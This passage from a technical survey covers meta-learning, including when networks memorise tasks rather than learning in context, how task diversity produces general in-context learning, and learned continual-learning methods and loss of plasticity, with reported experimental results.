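The outer algorithm's biases still affected how the learners developed. Partway through outer-loop training, the LSTMs could learn low frequencies within an episode but not high ones, and their contexts interfered with each other. But in linear regression, they became able to learn the weak directions before the strong ones, the reverse of an ordinary network's order. So a designer cannot assume that a half-trained learner has the outer algorithm's biases. Rabinowitz also warns against comparing the two levels too directly,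 because ordinary training finds one function while the outer loop finds a method for learning many functions.

The fast learning required a long outer loop, with 80 million episodes for linear regression and 800 million for the waves. An LSTM trained on functions with only the three higher frequencies did not fit the two lower ones at all. Ordinary networks learn low frequencies most easily, so the outer loop had replaced that weak bias with a much stronger one from the training tasks.

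### Scoring well without using the examples

The tasks also determine whether a network needs the examples it is given. Suppose each task is to tell five animals apart in photographs. If every animal keeps the same label throughout training, a network can memorise the labels and ignore the examples without making errors. It then has no way to learn the label of an animal it has never seen.

Yin and colleagues analysed this problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020). In one of their tests, a network had to predict an object's angle from a picture, relative to a reference orientation that differed between objects. The network was supposed to infer the reference orientation from the examples, but it could instead memorise the orientation for each training object.

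The usual precaution is to assign the labels at random in every episode, so that a network that ignores its examples gets only 20% of five-way choices right. Designers cannot shuffle everything, though, because an angle or a temperature has a fixed meaning. For such cases, Yin and colleagues proposed a penalty on the information that the weights store about the training tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\text{outer loss}\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, r).$$

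Here q describes the trained weights with random noise added, and r is a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the tasks. Storing many precise facts in the weights makes q differ more from r, which increases the penalty. The penalty does not apply to information that the network reads from its examples. β sets the strength of the penalty. Yin and colleagues reported large improvements on tasks that the unpenalised learners had solved by memorising.

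Random labels also allow another shortcut. A network that has memorised what the training animals look like needs the examples only to determine which label each animal has this time. With five known animals there are 120 possible assignments, and one example of each of four animals is enough to identify the right one. The network's accuracy would rise as it saw examples, which looks like learning, but it might be unable to learn an unfamiliar animal.

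### From memorising to general learning

Kirsch and colleagues showed how one of these behaviours replaces another as the number of tasks grows. They made many tasks from one dataset of handwritten digits, giving each task its own random matrix to scramble the pixels and its own fixed assignment of the ten labels. A transformer received a sequence of labelled pictures from one task and predicted each label from the examples before it. To tell what the transformer had learned, they compared its first and last predictions in a sequence.

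| Behaviour | Number of training tasks | Improves with examples on training tasks | Improves with examples on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Small | No | No |
| Identifying the task | Intermediate | Yes | No |
| General learning | Large | Yes | Yes |

General learning required at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network. A network that saw only one picture at a time could fit more tasks as it got larger, but it never generalised to new ones.

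A rough calculation suggests that the transformer is unlikely to have just matched each new task to a similar old one. If a task had a single hidden number between −1 and 1, ten evenly spaced training tasks would put every new task within 0.1 of a known one. With ten hidden numbers, the same coverage would take 10¹⁰ tasks. The random matrices contain far more than ten numbers, so 8,192 of them can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

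The learner also worked on other datasets. After outer-loop training on digits alone, it learned to classify pictures of clothing as accurately as a transformer whose outer loop had trained on clothing. The table gives the accuracy of several learners on their hundredth picture, after 99 examples. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Learner, after outer-loop training on digits if it has any | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
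|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| VSML, which has extensive weight sharing built in | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 17.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |

The transformer came fairly close to VSML without the same built-in structure, but it needed thousands of tasks to do so. MAML may have scored low because it relies on reused features, which help little when every task scrambles the pixels differently. General learning was also slow on difficult images. When Kirsch and colleagues supplied features from a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45%.

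These results date from 2022 and cover only about a hundred examples per task, whereas ordinary training methods can use millions. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, distinguishes learners that adapt quickly to tasks like those they trained on from ones that work on very different problems, and says that most learned learners are the first kind.

### Memorising as a first step

Making memorisation hard can also stall the outer loop. With many scrambled tasks, Kirsch and colleagues' transformer made almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps, and then its loss fell sharply. Larger batches of tasks shortened the plateau, while more training tasks lengthened it. Some networks were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps.

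During the plateau, the network memorised small regularities in its training tasks, and its performance on new tasks got slightly worse. This suggested that a little memorisation might help general learning begin. Kirsch and colleagues tested this by using the same label assignment for part of every batch. The plateau disappeared, and the network went from memorising to general learning, even when a large part of the batch had the fixed labels.

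Removing every easy solution may therefore also remove the first step toward the desired one. The fixed labels did no harm here because the other tasks in the batch still required learning. If every task had kept the same labels, the network could have learned only the shortcut.

### A threshold that an ideal learner would not have

Raventós and colleagues found a similar transition with linear regression in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They trained transformers on different numbers of hidden functions and compared them with two ideal predictors, one whose prior contained only the functions in the training set and another whose prior covered all the linear functions from which that set was drawn.

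When trained on fewer than a certain number of functions, the transformers behaved like the first predictor and failed on new functions. With more, they behaved like the second and learned new functions nearly as well as possible. This is surprising because the first predictor is still the best one for the training set, however many functions the set contains, so the transformers became general by falling short of the exact optimum.

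That complicates the earlier Bayesian account, in which a well-trained learner's prior matches its task distribution. With thousands of training functions, the two predictors may differ so little in score that training produces the general one, which is probably simpler to represent. If so, generality depends on a limitation of the network or its training, and a designer cannot be sure that more training will preserve it. Wakayama and Suzuki's 2026 bound does not settle the question, because it applies to training in which each episode has its own function, not to training that repeats a fixed set.

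### How in-context learning can fade

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues studied which data lead to in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters and varied how often each class of character appeared. Networks used the context more when examples of a class came in bursts, when there were many rare classes, and when the same class could have different labels. These conditions make recent examples useful and make it difficult to rely on the weights.

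Natural language has similar properties. A person's name may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages. Also, a few words are common and a huge number are rare. When class frequencies followed this pattern, Chan and colleagues' networks could keep both in-context and in-weights learning.

A year later, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning may not last. Their data let a network find the right label either by using its context or by remembering the class in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then faded with further training as the networks came to rely on their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the change.

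Kirsch and colleagues saw networks memorise first and develop general learning later, the opposite of the order Singh and colleagues saw. The difference probably comes from what the weights could eventually store. Kirsch and colleagues' successful networks were trained on thousands of scrambled tasks, which were hard to memorise in full. Singh and colleagues' classes kept the same labels, so the network could slowly store them in its weights. Once the weights and the context both gave the right answer, being able to learn from new examples no longer lowered the loss.

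Singh and colleagues found that penalizing large weights might help in-context learning persist. These experiments used small networks and artificial data, so they show that in-context learning can fade, but not how common this is in large models trained on more varied text.

### Recognising a world or learning it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, tested these ideas on world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. They distinguish two ways a longer context can improve these predictions. A network can recognise which of its training environments it is in, or it can learn how the current environment works from the context itself.

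They derive upper limits on the error of each. For learning, in an environment with S states, A actions and O possible observations, the limit after T steps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,O\,S\,A\,\log(4O/\delta)}{T}},$$

which holds with probability 1 − δ once T is large enough. A context four times longer halves it. For recognition, part of the limit also shrinks as T grows, but another part is the difference between the new environment and the closest one from training. No amount of context reduces that part. The narrow coin learner from earlier had the same problem with an unfamiliar coin.

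The formulas suggest that many simple training environments favour learning, while a few complicated ones favour recognition. They needed testing because they compare upper limits on error rather than actual errors, and because they assume that the context covers all states and actions evenly.

Wang and colleagues first used a simulated cart that balances a pole, and varied the gravity, masses and pole length. They trained networks on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 versions of this task, with a similar amount of data for each network. The network trained on four versions did well on those four and badly on others. Training on 8,000 versions from a narrow range gave results similar to training on 16 from a wide range. The network trained on 8,000 versions from the wide range did best on new versions, but it needed more than ten steps of context before it outperformed the four-version network on the four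 versions that network was trained on.

They then trained networks to predict images while moving through mazes. Each of the four training sets below had 320 million images. The scores, in decibels, measure how closely the predicted next image matched the real one after 10,000 steps of context. Higher is better.

| Training mazes | Steps in each recording | Score in training mazes | Score in new mazes |
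|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 | 26.00 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 25.05 | 24.65 |
| 128 | 100 | 21.77 | 19.63 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 20.48 | 20.31 |

With long recordings, the network trained on 128 mazes did slightly better in those mazes but lost about 4.5 decibels in new ones, while the network trained on 32,000 mazes lost only 0.4. When Wang and colleagues shuffled some of the observations in the networks' context, the performance of the network trained on 32,000 mazes dropped more, as expected if it relied on the context and the other network relied more on its weights.

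Even in new mazes, the network trained on 128 mazes improved from 17.54 after one step of context to 21.52 after 10,000, so it must have learned more than how to recognise old mazes. Recording length mattered at least as much as the number of mazes, since training on 32,000 mazes with short recordings gave a lower score in new mazes than training on 128 with long ones.

The cart experiment also showed something like the fading that Singh and colleagues described. When the network was trained on four carts, an early version did worse on those carts than the final version but considerably better on new ones. Further training had improved the score that the outer loop measured while reducing the network's ability to adapt.

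### More classes or more pictures

More training data can mean more kinds of things to learn about or more examples of the same things. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 30 image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. In each task, the transformer had to classify an image after being given five examples from each of five classes.

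Each test used a domain left out of training. Accuracy improved as the number of training datasets rose from 9 to 18 to 27, although the gains were modest for microscopy, manufacturing and printed characters. Drawing each task from a single dataset worked about as well as mixing datasets within a task, and sometimes better.

To compare the effects of adding classes and adding pictures, they trained on three versions of the collection, leaving out the printed characters, and tested on six outside datasets. The middle version mainly added classes to the smallest, with the same number of pictures in each class. Accuracy rose from 62% to 89% on bird species and from 64% to 78% on satellite images. The largest version added many more pictures of the same classes, but accuracy rose by only about one more point on each. The first step also increased the total number of pictures, so it does not completely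 separate the two effects. The second step is more informative because it added only pictures, and accuracy barely changed.

This broadly confirms Chan and colleagues' finding about the number of classes and extends it beyond a single dataset of characters. It is less clear how much the transformer's own learning contributed, because its input features came from a network already trained on more than a million photographs.

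Extra pictures did let accuracy improve for longer. On the middle version, accuracy on new classes peaked within 200 passes through the data and then fell, probably because the network had begun to memorise specific examples. On the largest version, accuracy rose more slowly but was still improving when training ended.

A changing supply of data may have a similar benefit. Braccaioli and colleagues also trained a network on the 30 datasets one after another, for 20 passes each, without returning to old ones. Backward transfer was −4.6 percentage points after the fifth domain but +3.8 by the end, meaning the network had become better at classifying new classes from earlier domains while training on later ones. Part of this improvement may be because 20 passes were too few to finish learning any dataset. Still, the result suggests that training on new data can strengthen a general skill instead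 of overwriting it.

### Which remedies change the solution

Assigning new random labels in every episode changes which solution scores best, because a network that ignores its examples then cannot do better than chance, however long the outer loop trains. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, each task kept its own label assignment, so with few tasks the network could still memorise them all. Even with new labels, a network can recognise familiar classes, and preventing that requires unfamiliar classes or environments as well.

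A larger but fixed set of tasks mainly makes memorisation take longer, possibly long enough that the network learns a general method first and keeps it, as Raventós and colleagues' networks did above the threshold. But the training score doesn't guarantee this, because memorising the set would score at least as well. Generating a new task for every episode is safer, since the network never trains on the same task twice. The network can still learn a method that works only within the generator's range, like the attention layer whose step size suited one range of inputs.

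A penalty on stored information changes the objective, and it works best with many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising one task takes 100 bits and a general learning method takes 100,000. With 500 tasks, memorising takes only 50,000 bits, so the penalty favours it. With 5,000 tasks, memorising takes 500,000 bits, five times as many as the general method, so the penalty favours the general method. If the penalty's weight, β, is too small, the network may still memorise, and if it is too large, the network may not be able to store the general method either.

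Stopping the outer loop early can preserve a network that still adapts well, like the early cart network, but it doesn't change the objective, so more training of the same kind would push the network toward memorising. The designer also needs to test the network on new tasks to decide when to stop, because the training loss may keep improving after its ability to adapt has started to decline.

None of these remedies makes adaptation last beyond the training lifetime. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 recordings from simulated houses, each 2,000 steps long. In new houses, its score was 24.92 after 1,000 steps of context but fell to 22.98 after 10,000. The network that had first trained on long recordings of 32,000 mazes kept its long-context ability after further training on 5,000 of the shorter house recordings but began to lose it with 40,000, so a learner can lose the ability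 to use a long context if later training only rewards using a short one.

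## Training a learner to remember

Most of the outer loops described so far clear the learner's memory between tasks, so their scores don't depend on whether the learner remembers an old task after learning a new one. One remedy is to give the learner several tasks in a row and then test it on all of them. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, made such a test part of the outer objective. Their learner stopped forgetting on sequences about as long as those in its training, but on longer ones it forgot more and became worse at learning new tasks.

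### A weight matrix that rewrites itself

The learner is a small network that reads labelled images one at a time. Its central layers come from Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, who revived an idea from the 1990s. At step t, the matrix W multiplies its input u, which encodes an image and its label, and the result has four parts:

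$$[o_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t] = W_{t-1}\,u_t.$$

The output o goes to the next layer. The key k, the query q and the number β (beta) determine how the matrix changes:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big) \otimes \phi(k_t).$$

Here φ is the softmax function, which turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ turns β into a step size between 0 and 1. The matrix W works as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Before the update, it returns Wφ(k) for the new key k, and the update moves this value toward Wφ(q). The operation ⊗ combines the change in value with the key into a matrix of the same shape as W.

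The same matrix produces the keys, the queries and the step sizes, so each update also changes how the network will learn from later examples. In these layers, the outer loop trains only the initial matrix W₀, and every new sequence starts from it. This is in-context learning, because W₀ stays fixed and the changing copy serves as the memory. The memory stays the same size however long the sequence gets, which suits a learner meant to run for a lifetime.

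A memory of this kind forgets when keys overlap. As an illustration, suppose it holds a single row of two numbers and takes full steps. It first stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0), so the row becomes (1, 0). It then has to store 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8), for which it currently returns 0.6. The update subtracts 0.6 times the new key, and the row becomes (0.64, −0.48). The old key now returns 0.64 instead of 1. In general, storing something under k changes what the memory returns for another key k′ by

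$$\text{step size} \times \text{error} \times (k \cdot k').$$

If the second key had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old value would not have changed. An outer loop can therefore reduce forgetting by finding a W₀ that makes the keys for different tasks barely overlap, or one that leads to smaller steps when an update would damage old values.

### Scoring the old task again

Irie and colleagues trained the network on pairs of tasks, A and then B. Each task had five classes with 15 labelled examples of each. Both tasks used the same five labels, so "label 1" might mean one handwritten character in A and a kind of dog in B. If W_A is the matrix after the examples of A, and W_AB is the matrix after the examples of both, the outer loop minimizes

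$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) \;-\; \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB}) \;-\; \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB}).$$

In each term, x is a new image from the task and y is its correct label. The network lowers this loss by learning A, learning B after A, and still classifying images from A correctly after learning B. The last term rewards retention, and the term for learning B also rewards forward transfer.

They trained the same network with and without the retention term to see what the term does. The 2025 journal version gives these accuracies on classes that the outer loop had not used. FC100 is a collection of small colour photographs, and random guessing would give 20%.

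| First task, then second task | Retention term | First task, learned alone | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, then MiniImagenet | No | 97.6% | 22.9% | 52.8% |
| Omniglot, then MiniImagenet | Yes | 98.3% | 98.2% | 54.4% |
| MiniImagenet, then Omniglot | No | 52.1% | 20.4% | 97.8% |
| MiniImagenet, then Omniglot | Yes | 54.8% | 54.6% | 98.0% |
| FC100, then MiniImagenet | No | 49.7% | 21.3% | 55.0% |
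| FC100, then MiniImagenet | Yes | 53.8% | 46.2% | 52.5% |

Without the retention term, the network almost completely forgot the first task after learning the second. Irie and colleagues call this in-context catastrophic forgetting. With the term, the network retained the first task, though it lost about eight points when both tasks consisted of photographs. The researchers explain that similar tasks are harder to keep apart when they share labels, because a class in one task may look like a differently labeled class in the other.

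The forgetting developed during outer-loop training. Irie and colleagues measured the retention loss in networks that were not trained to reduce it. In one run, the network first learned to learn Omniglot tasks, and its retention of them improved because it couldn't yet learn anything that would overwrite them. After about 2,800 outer-loop steps, it also began to learn MiniImagenet tasks within an episode, and from then on its retention of Omniglot got worse. In other runs, the network learned to handle both datasets at the same time, and forgetting grew as learning improved.

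The two learning terms give the same score to a network that erases A and one that keeps it, provided both learn B equally well. Irie and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds networks that erase A because an algorithm that ignores its effect on old tasks is easier to find. This differs from the bandit agents that never explored, whose behaviour was the true optimum of their objective. Here a network could keep the first task with little loss of accuracy on the second. With the retention term, accuracy on the second task was slightly higher for Omniglot and MiniImagenet in either order, and 2.5 points lower for FC100 followed by MiniImagenet.

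It also transferred to new datasets. The network trained on Omniglot and MiniImagenet learned five handwritten digits and then five classes from CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs. Its accuracy on the digits was then 81.5% with the retention term and 43.7% without it. With the term, accuracy was higher than the 75.4% measured before the network had seen the photographs. This would be positive backward transfer, although the results varied by about three points between sets of examples.

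*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) has since started to develop a theory of this kind of forgetting for tasks that share one prompt and a single attention layer. Information from earlier tasks can affect predictions about later ones in this setting, so the paper measures both how well the model generalises on each task and how much of each task it retains.

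### Earlier ways to reduce interference

Before this work, researchers mostly used a hand-designed algorithm for the inner loop and trained something around it. *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Javed and White, 2019) introduced OML, which trains the features. The outer loop trains one part of the network to compute features, then freezes it. A second part learns from those features by gradient descent, one example at a time. During training, the outer loop runs this second part through a whole sequence and then tests it on the entire problem, so interference between tasks raises the loss.

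Features can reduce interference in the same way that keys can. With a linear last layer and squared error, the same formula applies to a gradient step, with features in place of keys. Javed and White describe ideal features as those for which the solutions to different tasks are either parallel, so that progress on one is progress on all, or at right angles, so that progress on one doesn't affect the others. The features OML learned were sparse, meaning only a few were active for any input, which keeps overlaps small.

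In one test, a network learned ten sine waves in turn, seeing 40 small batches of points from each. With features from ordinary training, it predicted the tenth wave accurately but made large errors on earlier ones. With OML's features, its errors were almost even across all ten. Javed and White also tried training the starting weights, as MAML does, and found that this was not enough to prevent interference. This is plausible because gradient descent can overwrite the starting weights but not frozen features.

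OML already had trouble with long sequences. On Omniglot, each sequence contained 200 characters with five images of each, or 1,000 learning steps. Calculating a gradient through all of them took too much computation, so Javed and White did it five steps at a time, while still testing the network on everything it had learned so far.

ANML, from Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, adds a second network that turns parts of the first one on and off. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) writes its prediction as

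$$f(x) = g\big(e(x) \cdot h(x)\big),$$

where e computes features, h produces a gate for each of them, and g turns the gated features into a prediction. The outer loop trains all three, but h stays fixed during the inner loop. If a gate is zero, its feature contributes nothing to the prediction, so a gradient step doesn't change the weights that carry it into g. The gates therefore control both the network's activity and where it can learn.

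According to the same 2020 work on language learning, ANML outperformed OML. However, Irie and colleagues report that OML matched ANML after Javed and White fixed a serious bug in their published code, so the case for gating is weaker than the original comparison suggested. Beaulieu and colleagues themselves said ANML still needed testing on harder problems.

In 2021, Banayeeanzade and colleagues introduced GeMCL, a method that uses no gradient descent during the learner's lifetime. According to *Does language matter for spoken word classification?* (2026), an encoder trained by the outer loop turns each input into a point, and a bell-shaped distribution represents the points of each class. New examples update their class's distribution by Bayes' rule. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) describes a simpler, related method that represents each class by the average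 of its points.

Adding a hundredth class to such a learner leaves the stored statistics of the other 99 unchanged. Accuracy can still fall, because the new class may lie close to an old one. The method's form preserves the old statistics regardless of the number of classes in training, but it also prevents the encoder from improving during the learner's lifetime. Researchers still use GeMCL. *Scaling few-shot spoken word classification with generative meta-continual learning* (2026) tests it on a growing vocabulary, with five recordings of each word.

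### A comparison on handwritten digits

Irie and colleagues compared their learner with these methods on Split-MNIST, a standard test that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). In the domain-incremental version, all five tasks share two labels, so a network must output "first" for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the class-incremental version, each digit has its own label, and the network must choose among all ten. None of the methods may store old examples.

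| Method | Shared labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 10% |
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 71.0% | 24.2% |
| OML as published | 69.9% | 24.9% |
| OML, tuned for digits | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| GeMCL | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Irie and colleagues, two-task loss | 72.2% | not applicable |
| Irie and colleagues, further training with five-task loss | 84.5% | 84.3% |

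Learning without Forgetting, which trains a network to reproduce its older predictions, was the best hand-designed method in the shared-label test. The learner trained on only two tasks was about one point better, which is within the variation between runs. Further outer-loop training on sequences of five Omniglot tasks raised the learner's accuracy by 12 points, to 84.5%. This is still far from perfect retention, since ordinary training on all the digits at once gives nearly 100%.

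With ten labels, most methods scored about as well as a network that knew only the last pair of digits. GeMCL did far better because it keeps separate statistics for each digit. Its low score with shared labels also makes sense, because a single distribution then has to cover five different digits. Irie and colleagues note that its outer loop had not trained it for the shared-label version.

The comparison favors the learner with the five-task loss in one respect, because Irie and colleagues saved several versions during its further training and picked the one that did best on held-back MNIST digits. Its accuracy with shared labels was 81.6% when they picked by results on pictures of clothing instead, and 75.2% when they picked by results on CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tuned OML on held-back digits, so the comparison with OML is fairer than the one with the two-task learner.

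The further training, which used only handwritten characters, improved retention on digits but hurt it on photographs. On a version of the same test made from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 55.8%, not far above guessing. Adding MiniImagenet to the training raised the photograph score to 66.2% but lowered the digit score to 76.6%. At least for this small network, training to retain one kind of image did not improve retention of images in general.

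### Beyond the trained number of tasks

A longer sequence of tasks is a more important test of lifelong adaptation. Irie and colleagues gave their networks four tasks in order: classifying digits 0 to 4, five classes of photographs, digits 5 to 9, and five kinds of clothing. All four tasks used the same five labels. They compared a network trained without the retention term, one trained with the two-task loss, and one with a three-task loss.

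| Measured accuracy | No retention term | Two-task loss | Three-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, learned alone | 71.1% | 75.4% | 89.7% |
| First task, after two tasks | 43.7% | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| First task, after three tasks | 26.5% | 64.5% | 82.2% |
| First task, after four tasks | 24.6% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| Third task, just learned | 56.5% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Fourth task, just learned | 36.1% | 31.2% | 30.1% |

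Retention extended somewhat beyond the training length. After four tasks, the network with the two-task loss still remembered the first task much better than the network without a retention term. But it learned the third task far worse, reaching 33.7% compared with 56.5%. It reached 63.0% on the same digits when it learned them first, so its earlier learning was interfering. This is a loss of plasticity by the earlier definition, and it appeared after only two tasks.

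A network could score well on the two-task loss by protecting its first task so strongly that it had little room for a third. The three-task loss rewarded learning a third task, and accuracy on that task rose to 44.3%. Accuracy on the fourth task, clothing, was still only 30.1%, compared with 59.2% when the same network learned clothing alone. The similarity between the two sets of digits probably made the third task harder. The three-task network also trained on an additional dataset, so the number of tasks in the loss isn't the only difference between these networks.

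A longer test on Omniglot avoided the change of domain by using images that resembled those in training. The tasks again had two classes with shared labels. Accuracy was 92.3% with 5 tasks, 82.0% with 10 and 67.6% with 20. A learner that remembered some tasks perfectly and guessed on the rest would match these scores by remembering about 4.2 tasks out of 5, 6.4 out of 10 and 7.0 out of 20. By this measure, increasing the number of tasks from 5 to 20 added fewer than three to the number retained.

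Performance also depended on the number of examples. A network trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on ten-label Split-MNIST when given five per class at test time, but 65.5% when given 15. An ideal Bayesian learner would have used the extra examples to improve. This network seems to have learned a procedure for sequences of a particular length.

Irie and colleagues also tried much stronger features by training self-modifying layers on top of a frozen vision transformer, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. On a reduced version of Split-CIFAR100, with two classes in each of five tasks, the learner reached 68.3%. L2P, a method that learns prompts for a pretrained vision model, reached 83.9% on the original test, which has ten classes in each of ten tasks. The figures are not directly comparable, but the learner scored much lower even though its test was much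 easier.

Forgetting explains only part of this shortfall. Even when the learner learned the last of the five tasks by itself, it reached only 67.6%, compared with at least 85.6% on each of the others. Its outer loop had trained only on Omniglot and MiniImagenet, and Irie and colleagues conclude that it needs more varied data.

On this evidence, the learner has acquired a way of remembering that carries over to some new images and a few extra tasks, but not in general. A pure shortcut would have failed as soon as the datasets changed. As the number of tasks grows, the learner's ability to remember weakens, and its ability to learn weakens even sooner. Irie and colleagues find the learned procedure very hard to interpret, partly because their network contains 128 changing matrices, so nobody can inspect it to predict where it will fail.

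### Training on longer sequences

The natural way to extend the skill is to score more tasks, but the number of terms in the loss grows quickly. If the outer loop tests each new task along with every earlier one, n tasks require n(n + 1)/2 terms, which is 15 for five tasks and 5,050 for a hundred. Irie and colleagues note that many of these tests can run in parallel. They also hope that a network trained on a few tasks might generalise to many, but their own longer tests do not yet support this. Another option, already used in language modelling, is to carry the changing matrix from one training batch to the next without resetting it, but Irie and colleagues did not test this.

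Long sequences have been a problem for other learners too. At about the same time, Lee, Son and Kim (2023), in *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling*, trained transformers on whole sequences of tasks and found them an attractive option on seven benchmarks. The survey *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023) argued that extending such methods to episodes with millions of examples would require a breakthrough in sequence models. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) compared an LSTM-based learner with OML and ANML on Omniglot and concluded that the learner's rules interfere little with other tasks, but the sequences contained at most 20 subtasks.

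Learners that change their weights by gradient descent show a similar weakness when they must remember several things at once. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) used an outer loop to train language models to absorb a text through a weight update. Given several texts, these models did better than the original model but much worse than with one text, even though two of them were trained on updates from several texts together.

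### Replay, relearning and limited memory

If the learner may keep old examples, mixing them into later training is much simpler and works well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on six tasks in turn. After five more updates, the model kept 19.3% of its recall of the first task when each task's training used only its own material, and 84.8% when half of the material came from earlier tasks. Mixing made total recall over the six tasks about 2.5 times higher, though the model absorbed new material less well. It is unclear whether this trade remains worthwhile for longer sequences of tasks. The method also requires storing the old material, so learned retention is most useful where that isn't possible.

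Irie and colleagues' retention term also requires the learner to perform an old task without practising first. A person who hasn't spoken a language for years may fail such a test but recover the language within days. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) therefore also measures how quickly a learner regains its earlier performance on an old task. An outer loop could reward quick recovery by giving the learner a few reminder examples before testing it.

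*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing methods that apply meta-learning during a sequence of tasks. These methods meta-train on stored examples of tasks the learner has already learned, so they reward only the prevention of forgetting. The paper proposes training on new examples as well, to improve performance after a few examples. The criticism applies less to the method of Irie and colleagues, whose loss also rewards learning the new task, but their results on sequences with more tasks than in training show why that reward matters.

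Quick relearning may also be a more realistic goal for a memory of fixed size. Irie and colleagues accept that a learner must forget something once there is more to remember than its memory can hold. Their loss weights all old tasks equally, but lifelong adaptation only requires keeping what is still useful. A learner could be trained to choose what to keep if some old tasks returned more often than others in its training sequences and the loss gave those tasks more weight. It would then learn to expect tasks to return as they did in training, which might not match what it meets later.

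## Keeping the ability to learn over a long life

Irie and colleagues' learner struggled with a third task after only two others. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent can usually keep learning through more tasks than that, but many of them also get worse at learning new tasks over time, even when they don't have to remember the old ones. Several hand-designed remedies can keep a network learning for thousands of tasks. Outer loops have so far trained learning rules over much shorter lifetimes, which puts little pressure on those rules to preserve plasticity.

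### Thousands of equally hard tasks

Much of the current work builds on a demonstration by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They took 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet and made each task a choice between two of them, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million different tasks. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks do not get harder over time and all get the same amount of training, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

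The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they had lost nearly all the benefit of their hidden layers and did about as well as a linear network, which has none. Some did worse. The linear network cannot lose plasticity, because Dohare and colleagues reset the output weights before each task and it has no other weights.

In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of small photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Because the task got harder as classes were added, the test compared this network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the continually trained network did better, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

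In a third test, a simulated ant had to learn to walk, and the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Even when friction is constant, the data PPO learns from changes as the ant's behaviour changes.

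### Proposed causes

One suspect is the dormant unit. The usual measure compares the average activity of a unit h with the average for the H units in its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \text{average of } |h_k|}.$$

A unit is dormant if s is close to zero. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit's input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues found that most units became dormant in some of their networks, and that the networks' units became more alike.

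Growing weights are another suspect. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall size of the weights. In the ideal case, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged, so what matters is the size of a step relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, give this effective step size as

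$$\frac{\alpha}{\|w\|^2} \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{\|w\|} \text{ for optimizers such as Adam},$$

where α is the chosen step size and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, gradient descent's effective step shrinks to a ninth and Adam's to a third. The network then changes more and more slowly, although nobody has touched the step size.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) describes two more proposed causes of plasticity loss. Long training may flatten the loss in many directions, leaving gradient descent fewer directions in which to make progress. An optimizer's running averages may also still reflect the previous task when a new one begins.

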